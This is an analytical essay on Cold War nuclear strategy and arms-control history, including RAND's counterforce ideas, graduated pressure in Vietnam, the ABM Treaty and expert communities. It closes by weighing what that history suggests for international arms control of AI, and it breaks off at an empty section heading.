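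Kaufmann concluded that the country needed more ordinary troops and aircraft. Henry Kissinger drew a riskier conclusion in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), arguing that the United States could fight a limited war with small nuclear weapons. In 1955, umpires in the NATO exercise Carte Blanche had already simulated 335 nuclear explosions, mostly over West Germany, and estimated that 1.7 million Germans would die, not counting deaths from fallout. By 1961 Kissinger had largely given up the idea of limited nuclear war and preferred to rely on conventional forces.

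Kaufmann had meanwhile moved to RAND, where he and his colleagues applied the idea of graded punishment to an all-out nuclear war. They proposed that the United States should fire first at Soviet bombers, missiles and bases, spare the cities, and hold back a protected reserve that could destroy the cities later. The threat from this reserve would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities and to stop while they still had something to lose. The proposal added a way of ending the war to counterforce, which Borden had imagined in 1946.

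McNamara heard the briefing within weeks of taking office. He had inherited a war plan that would have attacked the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe in one enormous strike, and he ordered a new one with options. In May 1962 he explained the idea in secret to NATO ministers in Athens. He said a war in 1966 might kill 75 million Americans if the Soviets attacked cities, but 25 million if they attacked only military targets. He repeated the argument in public at the University of Michigan in June.

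McNamara's speech was poorly received. The Soviets had few missiles and kept most of them in the open, so a promise to aim at weapons instead of cities sounded in Moscow like a plan to strike first. If the United States fired only in retaliation, many of the weapons it was aiming at might already have been launched. The French, who were building a small force that could only threaten cities, heard McNamara dismiss such forces as dangerous. The Air Force took his speech as a reason to ask for more missiles and bombers.

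This last problem probably did the most to change McNamara's mind. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile silo, the United States needs 200 more warheads for every 100 silos the Soviets build, without limit. A force that only has to destroy cities after a Soviet attack can stop growing. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who both worked for McNamara, published some of the Pentagon's calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached their targets, they would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the share of industry destroyed to just 77%. Assured destruction, the standard McNamara used from 1963, was a brutal way to measure how many weapons were enough, but it gave him a reason to refuse the generals more.

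The war plans changed much less than his speeches did, and most American warheads still pointed at military targets. In 1974 James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst who had become secretary of defense, again announced plans for limited nuclear strikes. By then MIRVs were supplying plenty of warheads for them. RAND's strategists wanted to spare cities for a humane reason. But their plan would work only if the Soviets understood it correctly and cooperated during a nuclear war, and the strategists had no evidence that the Soviets would do either.

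### Graduated pressure in Vietnam

Of these theories, only the one about using conventional force as a threat was tested in practice. Schelling thought that the power to hurt works best while most of the harm is still to come, just as a kidnapper gains nothing from a dead hostage. In his view, a government that wants to change an enemy's behaviour should therefore begin with limited attacks, show that worse will follow, and make clear what would end the attacks.

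Schelling had promised to teach John McNaughton arms control. In September 1964 McNaughton was looking for military actions that would cause growing apprehension in Hanoi, and that autumn he helped draft a plan for air attacks that would slowly become heavier while American diplomats offered to talk. Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, began on 2 March 1965 and continued, with pauses, until the end of October 1968, but North Vietnam did not give in.

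In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan describes how McNaughton asked Schelling for help before the bombing started. McNaughton wanted to know what the United States should tell North Vietnam to stop doing, how it could check that North Vietnam had stopped, and what would keep North Vietnam from starting again after the bombing ended. They talked for more than an hour and found no good answer. Schelling did say that if the bombing had not worked within about three weeks, it never would. Kaplan treats the campaign as a test of Schelling's theory and thinks the theory failed.

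The theory left out a good deal. Coercion works only if the enemy values what it may lose more than what it is fighting for. American planners could increase the damage from month to month, but they did not know how much of it North Vietnam's leaders would accept to unify the country. Slow escalation also gave the North time to disperse its fuel and build air defences, and may have shown mostly that President Johnson was reluctant to go further. Officials had some warning of this, because bombing did not break the North's resistance in Sigma II, a war game the Pentagon held in September 1964.

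In *Blind Oracles* (2006), Bruce Kuklick holds the theorists much less responsible. He argues that politicians mainly used the strategists' ideas to justify what they had decided for other reasons. His argument is persuasive for Vietnam. Walt Rostow and General Maxwell Taylor both favoured bombing, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit a list of 94 targets quickly. Johnson held them back because he feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea, and this gave him good reason to escalate slowly even without Schelling's ideas.

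Critics at the time sometimes claimed more than they could show. In 1970 The Harvard Crimson quoted a 1965 study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in which Morton Halperin expected repeated tests of "will and nerve" with China. The Crimson suggested that such a doctrine might have guided the planners of the escalation in Vietnam. But Halperin was writing about China, and the bombing began in early 1965, so his study is unlikely to have started it. McNaughton's papers and his visit to Schelling are much better evidence of the theorists' influence. They suggest that the theorists gave McNaughton, a senior official, a respectable reason to expect results from a bombing campaign whose aims he could not define, but did not cause the campaign.

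In May 1970 Schelling led a group of Harvard colleagues to Washington to tell Kissinger that they opposed the invasion of Cambodia. But his ideas about arms control were still in tension with his ideas about coercion. The historian Francis Gavin points to contradictions between the two in Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling’s Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026). An arms controller wants the enemy to feel safe enough to wait, but someone using graduated pressure wants the enemy to feel increasingly unsafe. Gavin also complains that people often invoke strategic stability without defining it.

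### Wilson on the uses of stability

Wilson thinks the vagueness was useful to the people who invoked stability. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he says that American strategists talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and then applied the theory flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, "often as a justification for policies they preferred for other reasons." He attributes those reasons largely to the institutions that employed or paid the strategists, including weapons contractors.

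The bomber-base study supports his account of the order of events, since RAND recommended protecting the bombers two years before it wrote about mutual stability. But a reason for a policy can be good even if someone thinks of it after adopting the policy.

Wilson also traces the theory's vocabulary to other fields. Lawyers brought the word "deterrence" into nuclear policy from criminology. Senator Brien McMahon, who used it in a debate in September 1951, had lectured on deterring criminals when he worked at the Justice Department. William Borden was a law student when he argued in 1946 that fear of punishment did not stop pickpockets and would not stop a dictator. Wilson regards "stability" as another borrowed metaphor, and in a 2021 article he traced Schelling's version to macroeconomics. These origins make it harder to claim that the theory followed inevitably from the weapons, but they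 don't make the theory false, because bombers on an open airfield are vulnerable wherever the words came from.

People used the idea of stability flexibly. Most arms controllers cited it to oppose missile defences, while Wohlstetter cited it to support one. But to show that it was a pretext, Wilson has to find people whose private reasons differed from their public ones. His most disputed example is an article about missile defence.

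### The Bethe–Garwin article

In March 1968, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. The article examined Sentinel, the thin missile defence that McNamara had announced six months earlier. Sentinel's long-range interceptors would explode nuclear warheads above the atmosphere. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path there as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can release dozens of balloons and hide the warhead inside one. Clouds of fine wire also interfere with radar, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion leaves a region of electrically charged air that blocks it. The defenders could wait for the atmosphere to slow the balloons, but they would then have only seconds to fire Sprint, a short-range interceptor that could protect only the area around it.

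*Stopping Sentinel* quotes a letter to Bethe from Mack, a Seattle critic who had read that a base with Sprint missiles might be built five miles from the city centre. Sprint came from Nike-X, the much larger system that the government had decided not to build, and Mack worried that the thin defence was starting to look like a "destabilizing" thick one.

Wilson's account of Bethe differs from the usual one, in which he is a "citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race," as Garwin and von Hippel's obituary *In Memoriam* calls him. According to a review of Wilson's book by Matias, a technology researcher and not a historian, Bethe and a fellow physicist submitted a draft that supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Wilson also found that Bethe was a well-paid consultant to companies working on missile defences and on ways to get past them.

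Wilson made this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026, and the magazine then published several replies, some from people close to the two men, including Garwin's son Tom and the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both. The most detailed criticism of Wilson's sources is *Responsibility in scholarship*, by Barton Bernstein (2026), another historian of nuclear policy. Bernstein noticed that in 1960 the president's science committee wrote that there "may be valid arguments" connected with Nike-Zeus, and that Wilson left out the "may". Wilson also quoted a 1965 report in which a panel of the committee supported more work on missile defence, but he did not mention its warning, on the third page, that deploying a system might be to the "long-term net disadvantage of the United States."

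Bernstein's reading of the 1968 article suggests that Bethe and Garwin changed their views less than supposed. *Scientific American* claimed that the article would "nullify" the effectiveness of any missile defence system anyone had thought of. Bethe and Garwin wrote only about how to "reduce" it, which left room for a light defence or one that protected missile silos. They may well have started with a draft that favoured a light system and finished with an article that did not quite rule one out.

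Bernstein also has good evidence that Garwin did not hide his work. In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard, the system that had replaced Sentinel, and said in the letter, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." Garwin worked for IBM and, as far as Bernstein can tell, did no consulting for outside defence contractors after about 1952, which seriously weakens the claim that he was protecting his income.

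Bethe's case is less clear. Bernstein points to interviews in which Bethe acknowledged advising the government on missile defence. But readers who knew this would not necessarily have guessed that companies with a stake in the decision were paying him, and he should have said so in print. His failure to do so does not show that the money changed his views, particularly as some of his clients were working on ways to defeat the system. Wilson concedes that it is hard to know why the two men accepted the magazine's changes, but concludes that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders. This is hard to check at present because the government has closed Bethe's archived papers to researchers.

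The physics of balloons was the same whoever was paying Bethe, and opponents of missile defence needed people with access to secrets. *Advice and Dissent* describes how officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they had received about Sentinel and Safeguard. Only someone who had seen that advice could correct them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin* recalls that Garwin's name on a paper protected his co-authors from the charge that their calculations ignored classified facts. A critic could also give up his access. *Time* reported that the physicist Ralph Lapp, another opponent of the thin defence, cut his ties with all government projects so that he could speak freely.

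### Research and disarmament

Wilson complains more broadly that the arms controllers always recommended more research. He calls them "R&D elites" and their position a doctrine of development without deployment. They argued against building a system but for continuing to study it, which kept money flowing to laboratories, contractors and universities. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) quotes one of them telling a student protester in 1974, "I don't think finding ways of killing people is necessarily bad for society."

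A good deal of evidence supports the pattern. The 1965 panel recommended continued research on missile defence but doubted that the country should deploy it. *Insiders and outsiders*, an earlier thesis by Wilson (2014), showed that elite consultants founded a new field of physics, nonlinear optics, while studying lasers as weapons against missiles. The treaties fit the pattern too, since the test ban still allowed underground tests and the ABM Treaty still allowed plenty of research.

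But there are other explanations for it. A ban on deployment was easier to check than a ban on research, because a government can see a radar from a satellite but not what physicists are calculating. Funding research was also often a concession made in return for not building something. Bernstein suggests that the 1965 panel gave the supporters of missile defence a small part of what they wanted because some members were uneasy about the whole idea. The Joint Chiefs had demanded a similar concession in return for supporting the test ban.

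The same experts also stopped or limited some weapons. Schelling told The Harvard Crimson that the United States might have built a missile defence years earlier if his Harvard colleagues had not reached people working for McNamara. McNamara traced his doubts to figures on bombers, so Schelling's colleagues may not have been the only influence on him. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* gives much of the credit for the ABM Treaty to people who did not want nuclear interceptors in their suburbs. Wilson's own thesis describes experts rallying beside those residents and testifying to Congress while using their connections at the White House, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their opposition was only for show.

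Wilson is right that the arms controllers argued against disarmament, since they did so openly in books and journals. They pointed out that disarmament was hard to verify and that whichever side rearmed first would have a dangerous advantage. Wilson calls this a convenient argument for people who represented weapons research, but it was also a serious one, and disarmers never had a good answer to it. The arms controllers were less willing to admit how much risk they were accepting by keeping large nuclear forces for decades.

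The arms controllers probably didn't prevent disarmament, because hardly anyone in power wanted it. *Containing science* describes how officials questioned the loyalty of some scientists who gave moral reasons for disarmament, and answered technical arguments by promoting scientists who favoured nuclear weapons. The arms controllers' respectability may have made the disarmers easier to ignore, but the government was working against the disarmers anyway.

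Advisers also knew they could lose their positions if their dissent went too far. Robert Oppenheimer's career as an adviser ended in 1954 after he recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb (von Hippel, 2024, *Not just Oppenheimer*). Garwin's public opposition to missile defence and a supersonic airliner brought him into conflict with the Nixon administration. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, on which Bethe, Wiesner and Garwin had all served.

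## How long it took, and whether the experts made the difference

When Nixon abolished his science committee in 1973, three measures that experts had proposed were in force as agreements with the Soviet Union. These measures had taken between six and about eleven years to go from first written proposal to adoption by both governments.

| Measure | First written proposal | First institutional home | First official American offer | Agreement | Lead time |
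|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Schelling's essay, March 1957 | State Department planning staff, by January 1961 | April 1962 | June 1963 | 6 years |
| Test ban | Inglis's article, November 1954 | President's Science Advisory Committee, 1958 | August 1958 | August 1963 | 9 years |
| Limit on missile defence | Ruina's paper, 1961 or 1962 | The Pentagon's research agency, at the same time | January 1967 | May 1972 | 10–11 years |

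Each of these starting dates is open to argument. Schelling's essay recommended keeping channels open during a limited war but did not describe a telegraph line. Counting instead from the failed proposal of 1958 gives a lead time of five years. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, before the physicist David Inglis did. The 1963 treaty covered only some tests, and the Atomic Energy Commission suggested a ban of that kind in December 1958, which makes the lead time less than five years.

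In all three cases, the American government took roughly four to six years to adopt the proposal. Agreement with Moscow then took 14 months for the hotline and about five years each for the other two.

Two other fifteen-year intervals come up in this history, but neither is a lead time. RAND's economists took office in the Pentagon in 1961, fifteen years after Project RAND began, but RAND was not considering arms control in 1946. Schelling's essay came out in 1957, fifteen years before the ABM Treaty. He admired the treaty, but he did not propose it then.

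Six to eleven years is a better estimate for a specific proposal than the longer times we get by counting from 1946 or 1949. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for international control of atomic energy. The hotline and the test ban came 17 years later, and the ABM Treaty came 26 years later. Counting from Szilard's appeal for a truce in 1949, the hotline and the test ban took 14 years and the ABM Treaty took 23. Starting from 1946 would suggest that experts must begin decades ahead, but the report proposed an international authority over atomic energy, which the superpowers never created. Szilard's appeal described a relationship between enemies more than a measure they could sign.

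### People, theory and demand

These lead times combine the time spent training people, agreeing on a theory and waiting for governments to want the result.

Training time varied the most. McNaughton took two years to go from novice to treaty negotiator, and Halperin took eight to go from graduate student to leading the Pentagon's work on a SALT proposal. RAND spent five years preparing before the bomber-base study. An able newcomer could be useful in two years if a book and a teacher were available, but a group that had to develop the material itself needed longer.

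The theory took about five years, counting from RAND's 1956 study to the books of 1961, and it developed faster because diplomats needed it. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) dated the widespread change in thinking to "the last year or so" and attributed much of it to official interest in surprise attack, but he thought the revolution had "barely started". In March 1969 he told a House subcommittee, in testimony that *The emergence of cooperation* quotes, that people now thought differently, partly because technology had forced them to and partly because they had spent ten years "thinking and talking and writing and holding hearings and preparing budget justifications". By then, he said, the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main test for choosing weapons and designing agreements. The theory was in print by 1961, but officials needed most of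 the decade to get used to it.

Demand for the experts' work did not consistently come before or after the work was ready. For the test ban, demand came first. The public was alarmed in 1954, and the seismologists were still catching up in 1963. For missile defence, the Americans had their argument ready by 1964, but the Soviet government did not agree to talks until 1968. More preparation would have helped with the test ban, while on missile defence the experts mainly had to stay in the field until someone wanted their advice.

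### Adler's five steps

Emanuel Adler makes the strongest claim for the experts. His account in *The emergence of cooperation* is about how ideas evolve, and it runs through five steps:

1. Experts invent the theory.
2. A government selects. The arms controllers had rivals, and American leaders chose their ideas as the basis for negotiation.
3. The government retains the ideas, which become what officials expect and argue from.
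4. The ideas spread to the other side, in this case through Pugwash, Doty's group and official talks.
5. Both governments write them into a treaty, the ABM Treaty of 1972.

His case rests on the second and fourth steps. If American leaders could have chosen otherwise, and Soviet leaders came to accept an idea that had started in America, then the distribution of power alone doesn't explain the treaty. The Soviet timing gives him some support. Michael MccGwire, a specialist on Soviet strategy, had dated a change in Soviet military doctrine to the end of 1966. In his notes, Adler sides with a reviewer who saw it beginning in 1964–65, when Soviet journals were already discussing such a change. That is just after Ruina and Gell-Mann presented their paper in India, but it is also just after Khrushchev fell from power, so the dates can't show whether the American idea influenced the change.

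Adler grants that Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They feared American technology, including MIRVs, and they wanted to make parity official, improve relations with the West and save money. A sceptic could ask what these reasons leave for the experts' ideas to explain.

The evidence for the selection step is also weak, because Nixon selected the arms controllers' language but it is much less clear that he selected their ideas. After signing the agreements, he told Congress that they reduced fear by reducing its causes, which is pure arms control theory. In private, as Cameron shows, he shared many of his critics' doubts and thought that only American strength kept the world from going communist.

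### Three other explanations

Steve Weber, a political scientist whom Adler cites and disputes, explained superpower cooperation by the structure of the international system. In the usual version of this theory, states all do the same job and differ only in how much power they have. Weber argued in 1990 that, because of nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union had a job no other state had, which he called "joint custodianship". He reasoned that they had to manage the danger together because each could destroy the other and much of the world. On this view, they would have found some way to cooperate whoever was advising them.

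Cameron starts from the troubles each superpower had with other countries and its own public. This fills the largest gap in the story of the test ban by explaining why Khrushchev changed his mind in July 1963. Drawing on Marc Trachtenberg's work, Cameron argues that the Berlin crises grew largely out of Soviet fear that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk thought the Soviets might treat a West German bomb as grounds for war. A country that signed the test ban could not test in the atmosphere, which would make a first bomb much harder to develop. The treaty rested on an unwritten bargain that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone.

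The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, fits this explanation even better. Schelling's model of two frightened rivals does little to explain the treaty. China tested a bomb in October 1964, and McNamara thought West Germany and as many as seven other countries might soon have one. Each superpower then made a concession. The Americans quietly dropped a plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear missile ships with mixed crews, and the Soviets accepted West Germany's permanent place on a NATO committee for nuclear planning.

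The historian John Maurer treats arms control partly as competition. In his account, which Cameron draws on, Nixon could not get money from Congress to match the Soviet missile programme, so he used SALT I to cap it. He then shifted the arms race towards technology, where the Americans were ahead. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, insisted on new programmes, and the administration pressed on with the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and studies for a new land-based missile called MX.

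If these accounts are right, they should tell us something about when agreements came and what was in them.

| Account | When agreements should come | What they should contain | Hardest fact to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | After the experts' ideas win in Washington and reach Moscow | Measures that keep both retaliatory forces safe | SALT I left MIRVs free |
| Weber | Once each side can devastate the other after any attack | Anything that helps two custodians avoid war | Kosygin still defended missile defences in 1967 |
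| Cameron | When trouble with allies, other countries or voters is worst | Limits that protect the superpowers' position and leave room to reassure allies | The Berlin crisis of 1961 produced no agreement |
| Maurer | When a country cannot outbuild its rival | Limits where the rival is gaining, freedom where one's own side leads | The Americans gave up most missile defence, where they led |

Adler's account explains the timing least well, because the theory was in print by 1961 and the treaty that best expressed it came eleven years later. Weber's does better than one might think. Although the Soviets were far behind in missiles in 1963, Kennedy had already concluded that even an American first strike could not usefully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. But that condition lasted for decades, so it can't explain why a deal came in one year and not another. Cameron's account can, because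 Khrushchev gave up on confrontation after Cuba, and in early 1971 the White House badly needed a success somewhere.

It is harder to tell how much the experts shaped the treaties' contents. Maurer and Cameron explain why the agreements allowed MIRVs, a decision that arms controllers regarded as a serious mistake. McNamara also told the Senate that the test ban might increase the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The ABM Treaty is the hardest fact for Maurer to explain, but he replies that after the Senate's tied vote of 1969, Nixon might never have got the money to build the defence he was trading away. Scientists' testimony had helped to produce that tie, however, so their best-documented influence on the treaty came through American politics, with less help from Pugwash than Adler suggests.

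Without the arms controllers, the superpowers would almost certainly have set up some kind of hotline and probably agreed on an atmospheric test ban, perhaps a few years later. Some trade of American defences for Soviet missiles would also have been possible. A permanent treaty that nearly abolished missile defence and limited the power of radars is much harder to imagine without people who had a theory about why defences were dangerous.

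### When experts failed

The cases so far all ended in agreement. But expertise was generally neither missing nor weak where the superpowers failed to agree, which suggests that it didn't make the difference.

Excellent experts, including Robert Oppenheimer, worked on the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, presented a revised version, now called the Baruch Plan, in June 1946. The United States would put its atomic weapons production under an international authority. Other countries would promise not to make nuclear weapons and would open their facilities to the same authority, which would also promote peaceful uses. The expert report led to an official offer in three months, far less time than any measure in the first table took, because officials had asked for the report. The offer still failed. According to the Foreign Policy Research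 Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), the Soviets were already working hard on their own bomb and had no interest in giving it up. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to start talking to them earlier, but Churchill stopped him. The next serious attempt came nearly ten years later.

The comprehensive test ban is an even better comparison, because the same scientists, diplomats and leaders worked on it in the same years as the limited one. If anything, it had more expert work behind it, since nearly all the seismology was about underground tests. It failed in 1963 over inspections, and it kept failing even when the experts were more respectable. *2 Panels Urge a Halt in Nuclear Testing* (The New York Times, 1985) reported that the 23 American participants included James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary, and Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's former national security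 adviser. The United States went on testing until 1992. Governments signed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, 42 years after Inglis's article, but it has never entered into force.

A better-prepared American team at the Surprise Attack Conference of 1958 would still have met the Soviet refusal to discuss inspection without limits on weapons. The conference looks more like a failure for lack of expertise because the Western delegates prepared in a hurry, without a settled theory. A study quoted in *The emergence of cooperation* found that they often expected to convince the Soviet side by logical argument. But the scientists who met that summer to discuss test monitoring had even less time, and they agreed on a report. Their question was narrower, and both governments were at least willing to have it answered.

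So good experts were not enough to produce an agreement, and the hotline shows that two governments could reach one with very little expertise. These cases support only the more modest claim that experts help when both governments already have some reason to agree and the subject is technical enough that they could get it wrong.

### A history chosen for its ending

People rarely cite the Baruch Plan as a reason to train experts. *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Adler's article and concludes from it that expert communities can have a large influence on powerful institutions. One good case is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't show how often expert communities have such influence, and Adler was writing about the treaty that best fits arms control theory.

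The lead times have the same problem, because a proposal has one only if governments adopt it. The median of the three in the first table is nine years. Adding the comprehensive test ban and the Baruch Plan, and treating both as still waiting, raises the median to ten or eleven. If the ban on MIRVs that the arms control agency wanted in 1969 is also added, half the proposals have failed and there is no median. A fuller list would contain many more failures, and that list matters more to someone planning to spend a decade on a proposal.

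Hindsight also affects which early plans we count as precursors to later treaties. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a great many plans for dealing with the bomb, and we remember Szilard's and Inglis's partly because of what came later. If 100 plans each had an independent 3% chance of resembling a future treaty by luck, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of them did.

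### Schelling's complaint

Schelling did not think the success had lasted. In the winter of 1985–86 he published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Michael Krepon quotes it at length in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Schelling called the ABM Treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". He found the later talks on offensive weapons "mostly mindless" because negotiators had shifted their attention from the kind of weapons to the number. He wanted cheap, reliable forces that could not destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike or be destroyed in one. He complained that almost nobody gave a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, apart from saving money.

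This doesn't fit well with Adler's third step, in which governments retain the ideas they have selected. There were more arms control experts in 1985 than in 1960, they had better jobs, and the ABM Treaty was still in force. Yet both countries had spent the years since 1972 building accurate missiles with many warheads. Arms Control Wonk blames powerful domestic groups, including the weapons laboratories, the armed services and the missile manufacturers. Cameron thinks less had gone wrong than Schelling supposed, because the leaders had always cared more about preventing a war and keeping their allies than about stability, and new weapons helped them keep their allies.

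Schelling was also too pessimistic about what would come next. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev surprised almost everybody in the field by agreeing to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Two years earlier, Schelling had written that hardly any serious arms controller believed in the goal of reducing a whole class of weapons to zero.

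## Does the precedent carry over to AI?

Writers on AI have drawn on nuclear history since at least 2015, and they take quite different lessons from it. The argument about expert communities comes mostly from Matthijs Maas, who in 2019 applied Adler's study of the ABM Treaty to military AI. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, he concluded that organised communities of experts can "effectively catalyze" arms control. He limited this claim to military systems, many of which he expected to remain prone to unforeseeable accidents, whatever governments promised about human control.

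Langosco (2023), who recommended Adler's article in *Linkpost*, thought the arms controllers were in many ways like effective altruists, whose movement has taken a strong interest in AI safety. The likeness is partial at best, because Wohlstetter and Wiesner had spent years on secret government work before anyone adopted their proposals.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the failed attempt to bring atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. The other people working on the Acheson–Lilienthal plan knew little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and wrote much of the plan. He also introduced one of its worst flaws, a reliance on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists correctly called this impractical soon after the plan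 came out. Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to learn politics and find allies, which may do more good than slightly more research.

The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks the nuclear model would suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering may be the better guide. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

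Eoin McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that some people regard all such comparisons as a distraction from what is new about AI. Hatz (2025) offers a good defence of them in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz reviewed 43 works and found that writers often use nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to resemble a bomb. They borrow its vocabulary, learn from its failures, or cite its boldest plans to show that governments once took such plans seriously. But the argument for building expertise early rests on the prediction that a similar effort would bring similar results, so the differences between the two technologies matter a great deal.

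Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two scientists at an American national laboratory, make the most direct appeal to researchers in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that neither diplomats nor existing verification methods are ready for military AI. They cite Adler and the Pugwash conferences as models, but concede that it may be too early for arms control agreements on AI. They take three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead the work, AI is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

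### Companies and speed

In 1961, Robert McNamara decided how many missiles to request, so experts could influence that number by persuading him. No official has comparable authority over AI. Companies decide what to build and when to release it, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. Shaw, Herzog and Potter therefore argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that arms controllers should work with companies before a dangerous model is released. In April 2026 their centre held the first of a series of meetings inspired by Pugwash.

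Private ownership of AI changes whom the experts must persuade and makes them harder to hire. Shaw and colleagues report that few people are qualified and that competition for them is intense. Otherwise, private ownership may not weaken the precedent much. Washington can pass laws that bind American companies, which it could never do with the Soviet Union, and it still has a rival government to deal with.

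The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports Anthropic's estimate that others would take six to 18 months to match its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The SALT I talks lasted 30 months, long enough for about two to five leads of that length to begin and end. A treaty that named particular capabilities might therefore be out of date before anyone signed it.

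Nuclear experts' answers also went out of date. Wohlstetter and Hoffman knew in 1954 that missiles would soon defeat their plan for protecting bombers. But their question, how much of a force would survive an attack, was still useful for submarines and silos. AI specialists would also need ideas that outlast several generations of models, and it is hard to know in advance which ideas will. Hatz notes that the literature has already moved from the scientists of the 1940s to later treaties and inspectors, and warns that the best analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

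### Counting software

Satellites could count the missile launchers that SALT I limited, but not the warheads inside the missiles. AI poses a similar problem. A large data centre is easy to see, but an observer cannot tell from above what its chips are computing.

Later treaties included ways to detect some hidden differences between weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the SS-20, a missile the 1987 treaty banned, from the similar but permitted SS-25. Both governments could check the result against an agreed physical standard. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

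A trained model is also easy to copy. Someone can carry its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, out of a building on a disk, and a published model cannot be recalled. Vermeer describes a discouraging precedent in encryption. The United States used export controls to keep strong encryption from spreading, but the software spread anyway, and the government's legal grounds for stopping it were doubtful. The more hopeful proposals focus on the specialised chips that train the largest models. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker suggesting that chip verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification was, if governments prepare the methods beforehand.

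Limiting AI would also mean giving up more civilian benefits than limiting missile defenses did. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington research institute CNAS, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Interceptor missiles had almost no civilian use, so the ABM Treaty took nothing away from hospitals or software companies, whereas a broad limit on AI would affect both. Negotiators would have to separate dangerous uses from valuable ones, and that technical work is a reason to want experts. However, Oppenheimer attempted the same separation with denaturing, and it failed.

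A narrower target might allow a different kind of agreement. AMC Insights (2026), a publication by researchers in Uppsala, proposes that willing countries write a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the states that build most of them. It cites the treaty against cluster bombs, which has 111 signatories. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would not bind the largest military powers at first. It would depend more on public disapproval, and less on persuading a rival's experts, than the ABM Treaty did.

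### The missing theory of stability

By 1961 the leading books on arms control agreed that both sides' retaliatory forces should be safe from attack. No comparable idea exists for AI. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad international agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability".

One candidate is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each country would threaten to sabotage the others' AI projects to deter them from seizing a decisive lead. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the logic is partly reversed. Arms controllers wanted each side's missiles to be hard to destroy, so that neither side had to rush to launch them. The AI scheme works only while projects remain easy to damage. A government that saw its rival moving a project deep underground would have a reason to attack at once,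 the kind of pressure Schelling wanted to remove.

The theory of stability also depended on the diminishing returns of nuclear weapons. McNamara's analysts found that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little. A government could therefore accept an agreement that left its rival with more launchers. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which improvements in AI would similarly stop adding much. If a better system always brings a further advantage, a small gap may matter at every stage, and no one can say what level of capability is enough.

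Nuclear strategists had no settled theory in 1957 either. The lack of one for AI in 2026 could mean that AI is at an early stage, in which case people should be working on a theory now. But the strategists of the 1950s had all seen what happened to Hiroshima, and Vermeer thought in 2024 that descriptions of AI catastrophes still lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones. Some AI descriptions have become more concrete since then. Ferguson cites a flaw that Mythos found after it had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a widely respected operating system. But Shaw and colleagues describe a wide gap between people who fear human extinction and people who mainly fear a terrorist with an AI assistant. These groups would probably want a theory of stability to explain different things.

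### The side that is behind

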